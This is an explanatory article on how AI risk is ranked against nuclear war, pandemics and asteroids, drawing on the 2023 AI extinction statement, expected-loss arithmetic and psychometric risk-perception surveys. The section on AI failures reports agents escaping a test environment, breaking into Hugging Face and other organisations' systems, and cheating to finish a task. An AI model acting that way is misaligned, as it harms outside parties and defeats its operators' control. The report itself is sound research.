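# How people rank AI failures against nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, and why it matters

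## AI failures, familiar catastrophes and three ways to rank them

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with a long list of signatories. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. It is probably the best-known attempt to compare AI with catastrophes that people already understand. Other comparisons include asteroid impacts. People make such comparisons in opinion polls, forecasts and arguments about where money should go, and they often mean quite different things by "ranking".

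The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were among the signatories. So were the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals on the day of release. Some had worked on the risks to which AI was being compared, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. Critics suspected the companies of inviting regulation that would burden smaller rivals. Commenters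 on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, replied that most of the signatories were academics, who had no such stake.

The signatories endorsed the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI belongs among the problems that the whole world works on. The sentence they signed includes no probability or date, and it leaves out how AI might cause extinction and what anyone should do about it. It doesn't rank the dangers either, since "alongside" fits whether AI is the largest of them or the smallest. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets extinction, the worst possible outcome, beside pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, including ones that nearly everybody would survive.

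Readers easily turn that into a claim about size. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release describes the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a comparison that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* rejects as "a misleadingly simple analogy". Bruce Schneier, who signed the statement, explained two days after its release in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had signed because he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", as risks that deserve serious work and no panic, and he regretted having paid too little attention to the word "extinction". Schneier may well be unusual among the signatories, but his example shows that the list of signatories is not a count of people who expect AI to kill everyone.

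The Center for AI Safety still hosts the sentence, now titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, and some later warnings are more specific. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Tom Chivers, September 2026) reported that leading AI scientists had backed Paul Christiano, a researcher at Anthropic who sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His warning includes a kind of failure and a rough timeframe, both missing from the 2023 sentence.

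### What goes in the AI column

An AI failure is harm that an AI system causes by accident, through misuse, or by acting in ways its operators cannot stop or correct. Many lists also include damage to society that can build up slowly even when each system works as its makers intended. These failures differ so much in size and in the strength of the evidence for them that it is hard to treat "AI" as a single entry in a ranking.

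In an accident, the system gets something wrong and causes harm that nobody involved intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the common faults. It adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, give people less chance to step in before a fault does damage. In Mata v. Avianca, a small and well-documented case, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

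Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) recounts Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. An extreme case of misuse would be someone using AI to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. That would be both an AI failure and a pandemic, so a ranking needs a rule for such cases to avoid counting the same deaths under both.

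Loss of control is harder to document, partly because people disagree about what qualifies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped a test environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the event "unprecedented", and many headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with that label in *What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying that the agent did what its operators had told it to do and cheated to get there. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. According to ABC7, some observers pointed out that people had switched off some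 of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more strictly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Hugging Face breach meets at most the first half of that definition. It makes sense to treat the breach as a documented case of an agent exceeding its limits, and as evidence about how a real loss of control might begin. The report concluded that AI systems could not yet pose such a risk, but its evidence stops before December 2025, so it could not consider the July incidents.

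Slow social damage accumulates without a single identifiable event. The evidence is early and modest, but it suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and that people tend to trust automated systems without enough scrutiny. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share show more loneliness and less social contact. Nobody can attach a death toll to this damage, so it tends to drop out of rankings that count deaths.

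The well-documented AI failures are mostly not the ones people fear most. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that misuse, threats to the integrity of information and threats to critical systems are already more pronounced in actual incidents than other frontier risks. ABC7 describes two kinds of doomsday scenario, one in which a superintelligent system ends up controlling people and one in which a rogue state or criminal group uses AI as a weapon. People who say that AI is worse than nuclear war usually have one of these in mind, while those who call the comparison absurd may be thinking of failures such as AI inventing court cases.

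### Hazard, catastrophe and expected loss

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. A frayed cable is a hazard, and so is a nuclear arsenal that nobody ever uses.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Writers often set the threshold at 10%, which today means about 800 million people, far more than COVID-19 killed. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An AI system that took power and kept it permanently could cause an existential catastrophe even if most people stayed alive.

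Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If an event has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this year and would kill 5,000 people, the expected loss for the year is 50 deaths. Most hazards have several possible outcomes, such as a small nuclear exchange or an all-out war. To find the expected loss for such a hazard, multiply each outcome's harm by its probability and add the results. The figure is an average over many imagined years, so it may not match the toll in any actual year, which in this example is either zero or 5,000.

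### Fear, estimated risk and priority

People may rank hazards by fear, by estimated risk or by priority for action. A ranking by fear comes from asking people what worries or frightens them. A ranking by estimated risk requires someone to put numbers on probability and harm. A ranking by priority is about where the next year of work or the next million dollars should go, so it also depends on whether anything can reduce the danger, what that would cost, how soon the danger arrives and who is already working on it.

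These rankings can differ even for one person. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the Center's statement, while 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most. These answers are consistent, because a person can think governments should work on a danger without worrying much about it day to day.

Estimated risk and priority are easier to confuse. Under the forum post about the statement, one reader was surprised that the Center had left out climate change, and another asked about the ozone layer. Some replied that ozone depletion does not belong among the major risks because it turned out to be easy to solve, with substitute chemicals already available and only a couple of hundred factories to regulate. Others answered that the size of a risk is the harm it would do if nobody intervened, however easy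 the remedy. Both sides were partly right. Ozone depletion was a large risk that took little effort to fix, and an easy remedy is often a reason to act on a danger first.

Timing matters too. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they wrote, harms that AI was already causing deserved more weight. Schneier quotes this passage with approval. The argument is about priority, so someone could accept it and still believe that runaway AI would be the worst disaster in history. Christiano's 2026 warning directly contradicts its premise about timing, so anyone who uses the argument now has to defend that premise again.

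### One set of numbers, several orders

Ranking by estimated risk gives more than one answer, even though it looks objective. Three invented hazards illustrate this. Hazard A kills 40,000 people every year, roughly as many as die on American roads. Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. Hazard C has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people.

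| Hazard | Chance in a given year | Deaths if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | certain | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 billion | 8,000 |

A ranks first by frequency, B by expected loss and C by worst case. All the numbers are known exactly and nobody has made a mistake, so people who rank the three differently disagree only about which measure to use.

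Judged by experience, A would look worse. The chance that B does not happen in a given century is 0.999^100, or about 90%. So in about nine centuries out of ten, historians would record 4 million deaths from A and none from B, although B is two and a half times as dangerous on average. Anyone who looks only at global catastrophes would also miss B, because 100 million deaths is little more than 1% of humanity.

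C's rank could easily change. Its expected loss overtakes B's if its yearly probability is above 1 in 80,000, which is 12.5 times the figure in the table. An error that large would be very surprising for a hazard with a long record, but ordinary for an event that has never happened. The order also depends on what counts as harm. Extinction would prevent all later generations from living, and someone who includes them and puts the total loss above 100 billion lives will rank C first even at the probability in the table.

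Ranking by priority can change the order again. Suppose a fixed sum of money could either prevent a quarter of the deaths from A or cut the probability of B by a twentieth. The first option saves 10,000 lives a year and the second saves 5,000 on average, so the money should go to A even though B has the larger expected loss.

AI failures fall into all three rows. Everyday accidents and scams resemble A because they happen constantly and each does limited harm. A large attack that AI made possible would look more like B, and an irreversible loss of control more like C. But nobody has exact numbers for them to put in the table. In September 2026, ABC7 answered "No one knows" to the question of whether it is reasonable to fear a cataclysm from AI.

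### Who relies on these rankings

Voters mostly encounter these rankings in polls and headlines, as lists of what people fear most, and politicians read the same polls to learn what voters want. Advocates also use polls about worry to argue that a risk should be a priority. The Center for AI Safety, for example, cited a poll in its press release in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

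Governments have asked for something closer to expected loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments at the AI Safety Summit initiated the assessment so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk. Officials also face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. A funder with a fixed budget has the same problem on a smaller scale, since money granted to AI research can't go to vaccines.

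Safety researchers need to rank AI failures against each other as well as against other catastrophes. A team that ranks them by incident records will probably work on misuse, which has more recorded cases. If it ranks them by worst case instead, it will choose loss of control and have to justify that choice with far less evidence.

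## Measuring how people perceive a hazard

Asking people what frightens them most produces a ranking but doesn't explain it. For example, it doesn't show why nuclear power frightens people more than cars, which kill far more of them every year. In the 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, developed what is called the psychometric method. They asked people to rate many hazards on the same scales, then looked for the few dimensions that would explain the ratings. Hundreds of studies have since used the method's two main terms, dread and "unknown risk" (or unfamiliarity), for subjects as different as bird flu and genetically modified food.

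### The steps

The researcher begins by choosing hazards. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, took 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Then come the characteristics on which hazards might differ, of which they picked nine:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
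- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far personal skill or care can prevent death or serious injury
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Participants score every hazard on each characteristic from 1 to 7. The question about control covers only what an exposed person can do, so a low score doesn't show whether an operator or a government could prevent the harm.

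Participants also judge how risky each hazard is overall. In the Oregon studies, they sorted the hazards from least to most risky, gave the least risky one a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a hazard that seemed twice as risky got a 20.

The researcher next averages the participants' scores for each hazard on each characteristic. A study with 30 hazards and nine characteristics therefore produces a table of 270 averages, however many people took part. A factor analysis then reduces the nine characteristics to a few factors, usually two, and those two give each hazard a position on a map.

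### A factor analysis in miniature

Factor analysis looks for characteristics whose scores rise and fall together. The scores in this example are invented.

| Hazard | Dread | Fatal | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Air crash | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| New sweetener | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Hazards that score high on dread also score high on fatality, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. "New" and "unknown to science" also correlate at 0.98. But dread and fatality are only weakly correlated with the other two columns, at between −0.2 and 0.2. The four columns therefore hold only about two columns' worth of information, and the analysis replaces them with two new variables, called factors.

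A loading is the correlation between a characteristic and a factor. Its square is the share of the variation in that characteristic that the factor explains. With the axes drawn through the two groups of columns, dread and fatality have loadings above 0.99 on one factor and close to zero on the other, and the reverse holds for newness and scientific ignorance. Together the two factors explain all the variation in the table, which would be very unlikely in real data.

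The computer calculates the loadings, but a person has to name the factors. "Dread" and "unfamiliarity" would be sensible names here. On the map, the reactor accident is high on both, the air crash only on dread, and the sweetener only on unfamiliarity, while the bicycle is low on both.

The map can show only the characteristics included in the questionnaire, and asking about a characteristic can also make people consider something they otherwise wouldn't have. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein mention a survey in which people described the dangers of industrial sites in their own words. No one mentioned future generations, although people do express concern for them when asked in a questionnaire.

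### From accident statistics to questionnaires

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how safe is safe enough without surveying anyone. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so existing death rates would show how much risk people accept. From figures for several common industries and activities, he concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that the public will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, as from an involuntary hazard with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

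The assumption is doubtful, because people may put up with a death rate that they don't know about or can't change. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) re-examined Starr's relationships and named surveys as the other way to find out what risks a society accepts. Fischhoff and his colleagues surveyed 76 people in Oregon, who were either members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) or their husbands.

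These people did not think society had found the right balance. In half of their judgments they said the hazard should be safer, in 40% that its risk was acceptable, and in 10% that it could be riskier. They tolerated somewhat more risk from hazards with larger benefits, as Starr had predicted, but the correlations were only 0.42 and 0.31 in the two halves of the sample. Voluntariness mattered much less than he had thought. Its correlation with perceived risk was 0.08, compared with 0.64 for dread.

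Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine characteristics. The larger one mainly reflected newness, ignorance, involuntary exposure and lack of control, but dread also contributed substantially, so the factors did not yet divide neatly into dread and unfamiliarity. The smaller one mainly reflected whether a mishap kills.

The better-known division comes from later studies of more hazards and characteristics, which Slovic popularized in his 1987 *Science* article, *Perception of Risk*. His map placed 81 hazards by their scores on 18 characteristics. Dread now combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, gut-level fear and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity combined harm that people can't observe, delayed effects, newness and poor knowledge. Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology scored high on both. Nerve gas and large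 dams were dreaded but familiar, while microwave ovens were unfamiliar but caused little dread.

The distance between two hazards on such a map doesn't always match how similar people think they are. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people directly how similar 18 hazards were, and found that they grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its scores on the characteristics were very different. Slovic and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged nuclear power to be much like other ways of making electricity, probably because they all produce power. So people may compare a new danger with nuclear war because they dread both in similar ways, or only because they associate both with the same thing.

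### Experts, lay people and nuclear power

The 1987 article reprinted a comparison from the late 1970s that people still quote. Three lay groups (League members, college students and members of the Active Club, a business and professional group) and 15 professional risk assessors had ranked the 30 hazards by risk. These are their ranks for four of the hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
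|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, explained the gap. The experts' judgments of risk followed estimates of annual deaths so closely that the experts seemed to treat the two as the same thing. Lay people could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgments of risk followed those estimates only loosely. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one, predicted the League members' and students' judgments almost perfectly.

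Much of the difference for nuclear power came from how many deaths people expected in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out to be disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in a given year. Part of the dispute was therefore about facts, and better evidence could in principle settle it. The rest was about what "risk" should mean, and the experts had no special authority on that question. They were also a small, mixed group that included a lawyer and an economist, so their ranking of nuclear power in 20th place shouldn't be taken as the judgment of reactor engineers.

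The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more lay people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Perceived risk correlated with the wish for risk reduction at 0.81.

Unfamiliarity was more closely related than dread to how people interpreted accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people and to rate how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones. The ratings correlated at 0.71 with unfamiliarity, 0.58 with dread, and 0.92 with the two combined. A bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people reveals little about buses, whereas a partial meltdown that kills one person suggests that the technology is not fully under control. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed no one immediately, but it led to stricter regulation and higher costs for the whole nuclear industry.

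### What later studies kept and changed

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study as closely as they could. They recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013, dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions, and asked the other 75 nearly the same questions about the same 30 hazards. The order of perceived risk had changed little in 35 years (its rank correlation with the 1978 order was 0.83), and handguns, nuclear power and smoking were at the top.

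Dread and unfamiliarity also reappeared, and together accounted for 84% of the variation in the characteristics. Unfamiliarity carried somewhat less weight than before and dread carried more. Dread now included lack of control and involuntary exposure, much as in Slovic's version. Nuclear power dropped from an extreme position on unfamiliarity to 10th of the 30 hazards, but it was still the most dreaded. Because both studies had so few participants, Fox-Glassman and Weber treat such shifts as rough impressions.

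They also found that unfamiliarity lowered perceived risk. A hazard's risk score was about four points higher for each extra unit of dread, and about four points lower for each extra unit of unfamiliarity. This goes against the common summary that people fear new and poorly understood hazards. It makes sense given the hazards studied, since food colouring and preservatives were among the less familiar and handguns among the best known. The effect of unfamiliarity on perceived risk seems to depend a good deal on which hazards the researcher includes.

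In 1978, perceived risk correlated with the wish for more safety at 0.75 and 0.66 in the two halves of the sample. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest hazard but, on average, found the level of risk acceptable. That average may hide a split between people who wanted guns to be much safer and people who wanted them left alone. Either way, the evidence that people want more regulation of hazards they dread comes mainly from the early Oregon samples.

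Studies abroad mostly supported the two dimensions. *Risk Perception in Poland* describes surveys in Hungary and Norway that produced factors similar but not identical to the American ones. Several American studies also found a third factor, for the number of people exposed.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the Journal of Risk Research, analysed how Americans perceived COVID-19, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together for all four hazards, as did the two questions about knowledge. But for two of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. The paper analysed each hazard separately, so its factors describe how people differ over one hazard, whereas the Oregon factors describe how hazards differ from one another. Even so, controllability has been the least consistent characteristic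 in how it groups with others. It went with newness and ignorance in 1978 and with dread in the replication, and now it sometimes forms a separate factor with involuntary exposure. Because a dread score may not include controllability, the control rating itself is a better measure of whether people think they can control a hazard.

### A thousand hazards

Asking people to rate hazards is slow, so most studies cover a few dozen, and which hazards they include can affect the results. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) built a much larger set, the Basel Risk Norms. They started with 10,351 English nouns and verbs. People voted on whether each word could refer to a risk, and the researchers used software to measure how close it was in meaning to hazards from earlier studies. After removing rare, sensitive and duplicate words, they had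 1,004 risks, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence.

One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe each item on the list was, on a scale from −100 to 100, and another group of 2,360 rated the items on the nine characteristics. Each person saw only some of the list, but every item received about 150 ratings of riskiness and 47 on each characteristic. Both groups finished in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched.

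Across this wider range, dread and unfamiliarity were not clearly separate dimensions. One dominant dimension resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness and ignorance were at least as closely related to the dominant dimension as to the second. The neat map with two axes may partly result from the shorter lists of hazards used to produce it.

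Hussain and his colleagues then tried to predict riskiness without the nine questions. They used embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that words with similar meanings or uses get similar lists. Some embeddings came from large collections of text, and another came from free associations, the words people produce when they see a cue word. The researchers fitted each model on some of the risks and tested it on the others. The nine characteristics explained 81.8% of the variation in average riskiness, the free-association embedding alone explained 74.9%, and the best pairing of text and association embeddings explained 79.4%. The nine characteristics and the association embedding together explained 91.0%.

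The classic questions do well but miss something, which seems to be partly emotional tone and partly how common or familiar the word itself is. The embeddings can also estimate the perceived risk of words that nobody has rated, even in news headlines. These estimates describe how an average reader would probably react to a word and don't measure how dangerous the thing is.

### Averages and individuals

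Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, thought that numbers like these made the method look better than it was. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argued that nearly all the supporting studies used the same misleading procedure, so their agreement proved little. He objected mainly to averaging across people before the analysis, which removes differences between them that the model would otherwise have to explain.

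Averaging people's ratings of each hazard can greatly increase the share of variation that dread explains. Suppose a quarter of the variation in individual risk ratings comes from differences between hazards and the rest from differences between people. If dread explains 80% of the variation between hazards and none of the variation between people, it explains about 80% of the variation in the averages but only 20% of the variation in individual ratings.

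Slovic and his colleagues had already seen this in their own data. They calculated correlations from the ratings of 95 lay people both across the 30 hazards, using average ratings, and across people, for one hazard at a time.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Across hazards | Across people, mean of 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power | Across people, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
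| Fatal consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Dread helps explain why people rank nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, but it explains very little about why one person finds nuclear power riskier than a neighbour does. Slovic and colleagues called this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals, and offered some reasons for the low correlations. Careless answers and differences in how people use a rating scale weaken correlations between people, and if everyone dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain who finds it riskier. An American study that recruited 367 people for their very different opinions, from environmental campaigners to nuclear engineers, found many of the same relationships between individuals as between hazards.

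*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) accepts that averaging inflates the relationships, but rightly objects that most critics stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people at the same time. If the explanatory power then falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that factors like the classic ones explain more about individual participants than researchers had supposed.

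A ranking of hazards depends on the differences between hazards, so Sjöberg's objection weakens it only slightly. The objection is much more serious for anyone who wants to predict which people will worry, or who reads a high average for dread as a description of a typical person.

He also thought the list of characteristics was incomplete. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) names the sense that a technology tampers with nature as an important missing factor. The gain from free associations in the Basel study supports the view that the list is incomplete, whether or not tampering with nature belongs on it.

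### Values

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that societies choose which dangers to fear, and that these choices protect a way of life. On this view, people who value equality and distrust big business will find industrial technologies alarming, while people who prize free enterprise will worry more about whatever threatens markets. Dread would then result largely from people's values, and a questionnaire about dread would not capture the social process that produced it.

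The Oregon data partly fit this. The Active Club's businesspeople ranked nuclear power eighth, while the League members, whom the researchers considered liberal and environmentally minded, ranked it first. Yet *Rating the Risks* reports that the groups gave quite similar ratings on the nine characteristics. If people agree that a technology is new, involuntary and potentially catastrophic but disagree about how risky it is, something beyond those characteristics must explain the disagreement, and values are an obvious candidate.

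Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it cannot settle every question, and that such research can challenge political assumptions as easily as support them. They also gave up any claim to a universal map. Their reply defends the research as useful more than it answers the objection. A stronger reply is that survey measures of cultural outlook have usually explained only a small part of the differences in perceived risk. Sjöberg was among those who criticised cultural theory on such grounds, and his *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996) criticises both approaches.

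Both explanations can be true. Values may help explain why groups disagree about nuclear power, while its characteristics as a hazard help explain why almost every lay group finds it riskier than vaccination. Neither school can use ratings to decide whether policy should give weight to dread.

### Three shortcuts behind a rating

Few people calculate anything when they rate a hazard on a scale. Psychologists have described several mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that help explain their ratings.

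The affect heuristic is the habit of judging the risks and benefits of something from an overall good or bad feeling about it. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested it in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those told that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, and those told that the risk was high tended to lower their estimate of the benefits.

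The founding studies only appear to contradict this. Fox-Glassman and Weber, like the 1978 team, found no overall relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. But in both studies some participants rated only risks and others only benefits, so no one person's feeling about a hazard could have influenced both ratings.

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) told students and members of the League of Women Voters the yearly death toll from one cause, then had them estimate the tolls from 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones such as diabetes and asthma. On average, they thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed roughly 15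 times as many.

Availability may have affected the 2013 ratings too. The survey took place weeks after an airliner crashed in San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. Small aircraft and handguns had moved further towards the catastrophic end of the scale since 1978 than any other hazard. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest a connection between the events and these shifts, but can't establish one from their data.

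Probability neglect is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for paying too little attention to how likely an outcome is when it arouses strong emotion. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, the typical answer rose only from $7 to $10, an increase of less than half for the same 99-fold rise in probability.

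A fear rating may therefore not be even a rough estimate of expected loss, which doubles when the probability doubles. If people respond to a catastrophe as they did to the shock, they will fear it almost equally whether they think its probability is 1% or much higher.

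## Finding where AI falls on the dread and familiarity scales

Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 entries in the Basel Risk Norms. Hussain and colleagues mention it as an example in their article but don't report its scores separately, so readers have to look them up in the public data. Those scores would be a baseline at best, because the raters finished before ChatGPT launched and saw only the words "artificial intelligence", which they could have taken to mean a spam filter or a threat to human survival.

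Two other surveys have published scores for AI. One compares it with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids but has no scales for dread or familiarity. The other has both scales but compares AI only with other digital hazards.

### AI beside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

Jeffrey Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* reports a summer 2017 survey of 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks, from cancer to extraterrestrials. Each respondent made 60 choices between two risks, for example by saying which one worried them more. A risk's score on each question runs from 0 to 1, and is higher the more often people chose it. This method keeps respondents from rating every risk as very worrying, which they could do on a scale from 1 to 7.

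These are the scores for AI and the familiar catastrophes, with each one's rank among the 100 risks.

| Risk | Worry | Disaster potential | Perceived deaths | Government's responsibility | Priority for government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.73 (7th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.11 (98th) | 0.86 (1st) | 0.66 (21st) |
| Pandemics | 0.60 (23rd) | 0.65 (22nd) | 0.28 (82nd) | 0.69 (19th) | 0.59 (37th) |
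| AI | 0.30 (90th) | 0.25 (97th) | 0.13 (96th) | 0.39 (69th) | 0.26 (88th) |
| Asteroids | 0.25 (95th) | 0.33 (85th) | 0.08 (99th) | 0.30 (83rd) | 0.21 (97th) |

In 2017, Americans placed AI close to asteroids and far from nuclear war. On disaster potential, AI ranked above only nanotechnology, hernias and extraterrestrials. But that index is an imperfect measure of catastrophe. Heart disease ranked highest, so many respondents were probably thinking of total deaths rather than deaths in a single event.

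Respondents correctly thought that neither nuclear war nor AI was killing many people, and gave the two almost the same score for deaths, but they worried far more about nuclear war. Beliefs about current deaths therefore can't explain the difference in worry.

Friedman argues that people's priorities for government depend mostly on values, in particular on how unfair a risk is to its victims and how far the government has a duty to protect them. Across the 100 risks, perceived harm alone explained about a third of the variation in priority. Adding unfairness and responsibility raised that to 83%. The equation that Friedman fitted is:

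priority = 0.287 × harm + 0.479 × unfairness + 0.370 × responsibility − 0.066

AI scored 0.17 for harm, 0.26 for unfairness and 0.39 for responsibility, which gives a predicted priority of 0.25. Nuclear war scored 0.15, 0.70 and 0.86, which gives a predicted priority of 0.63. Both predictions are close to the actual scores. Respondents rated AI slightly more harmful than nuclear war, so the whole predicted gap comes from unfairness and responsibility. Friedman concedes that people may use such judgments to justify policies they favour for other reasons, so the equation describes their priorities but doesn't prove what caused them.

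The respondents to the 2017 survey had not lived through COVID-19 or used a chatbot, so today's scores for both pandemics and AI could be very different. The survey is still useful as a starting point. It also gives reason to doubt that films about killer robots have always made people fear AI, since those films were already decades old when AI ranked 90th for worry.

### Seven digital hazards in Italy

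*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) measured dread and unfamiliarity directly in an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT. Participants rated the overall risk of seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, then scored each hazard on nine characteristics. The researchers averaged five of these (uncontrollable, many people exposed, terrifying, fatal, involuntary) into a dread score and the other four (delayed effects, new, unknown to workers, unknown to experts) into an unfamiliarity score.

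| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

AI was the least familiar hazard, by almost a full point. Carbone and colleagues place it in the quarter of the map where dread and unfamiliarity are both high, though both scores are only about half a point above the middle of the scale. Malware and the two kinds of theft all caused more dread than AI.

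Italian participants who dreaded AI more also tended to rate it as riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the strongest for any of the seven hazards. Unfamiliarity had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−0.05). Fox-Glassman and Weber had found that less familiar hazards seemed slightly safer, although they compared hazards rather than people. Neither result supports the idea that people fear AI simply because it is new.

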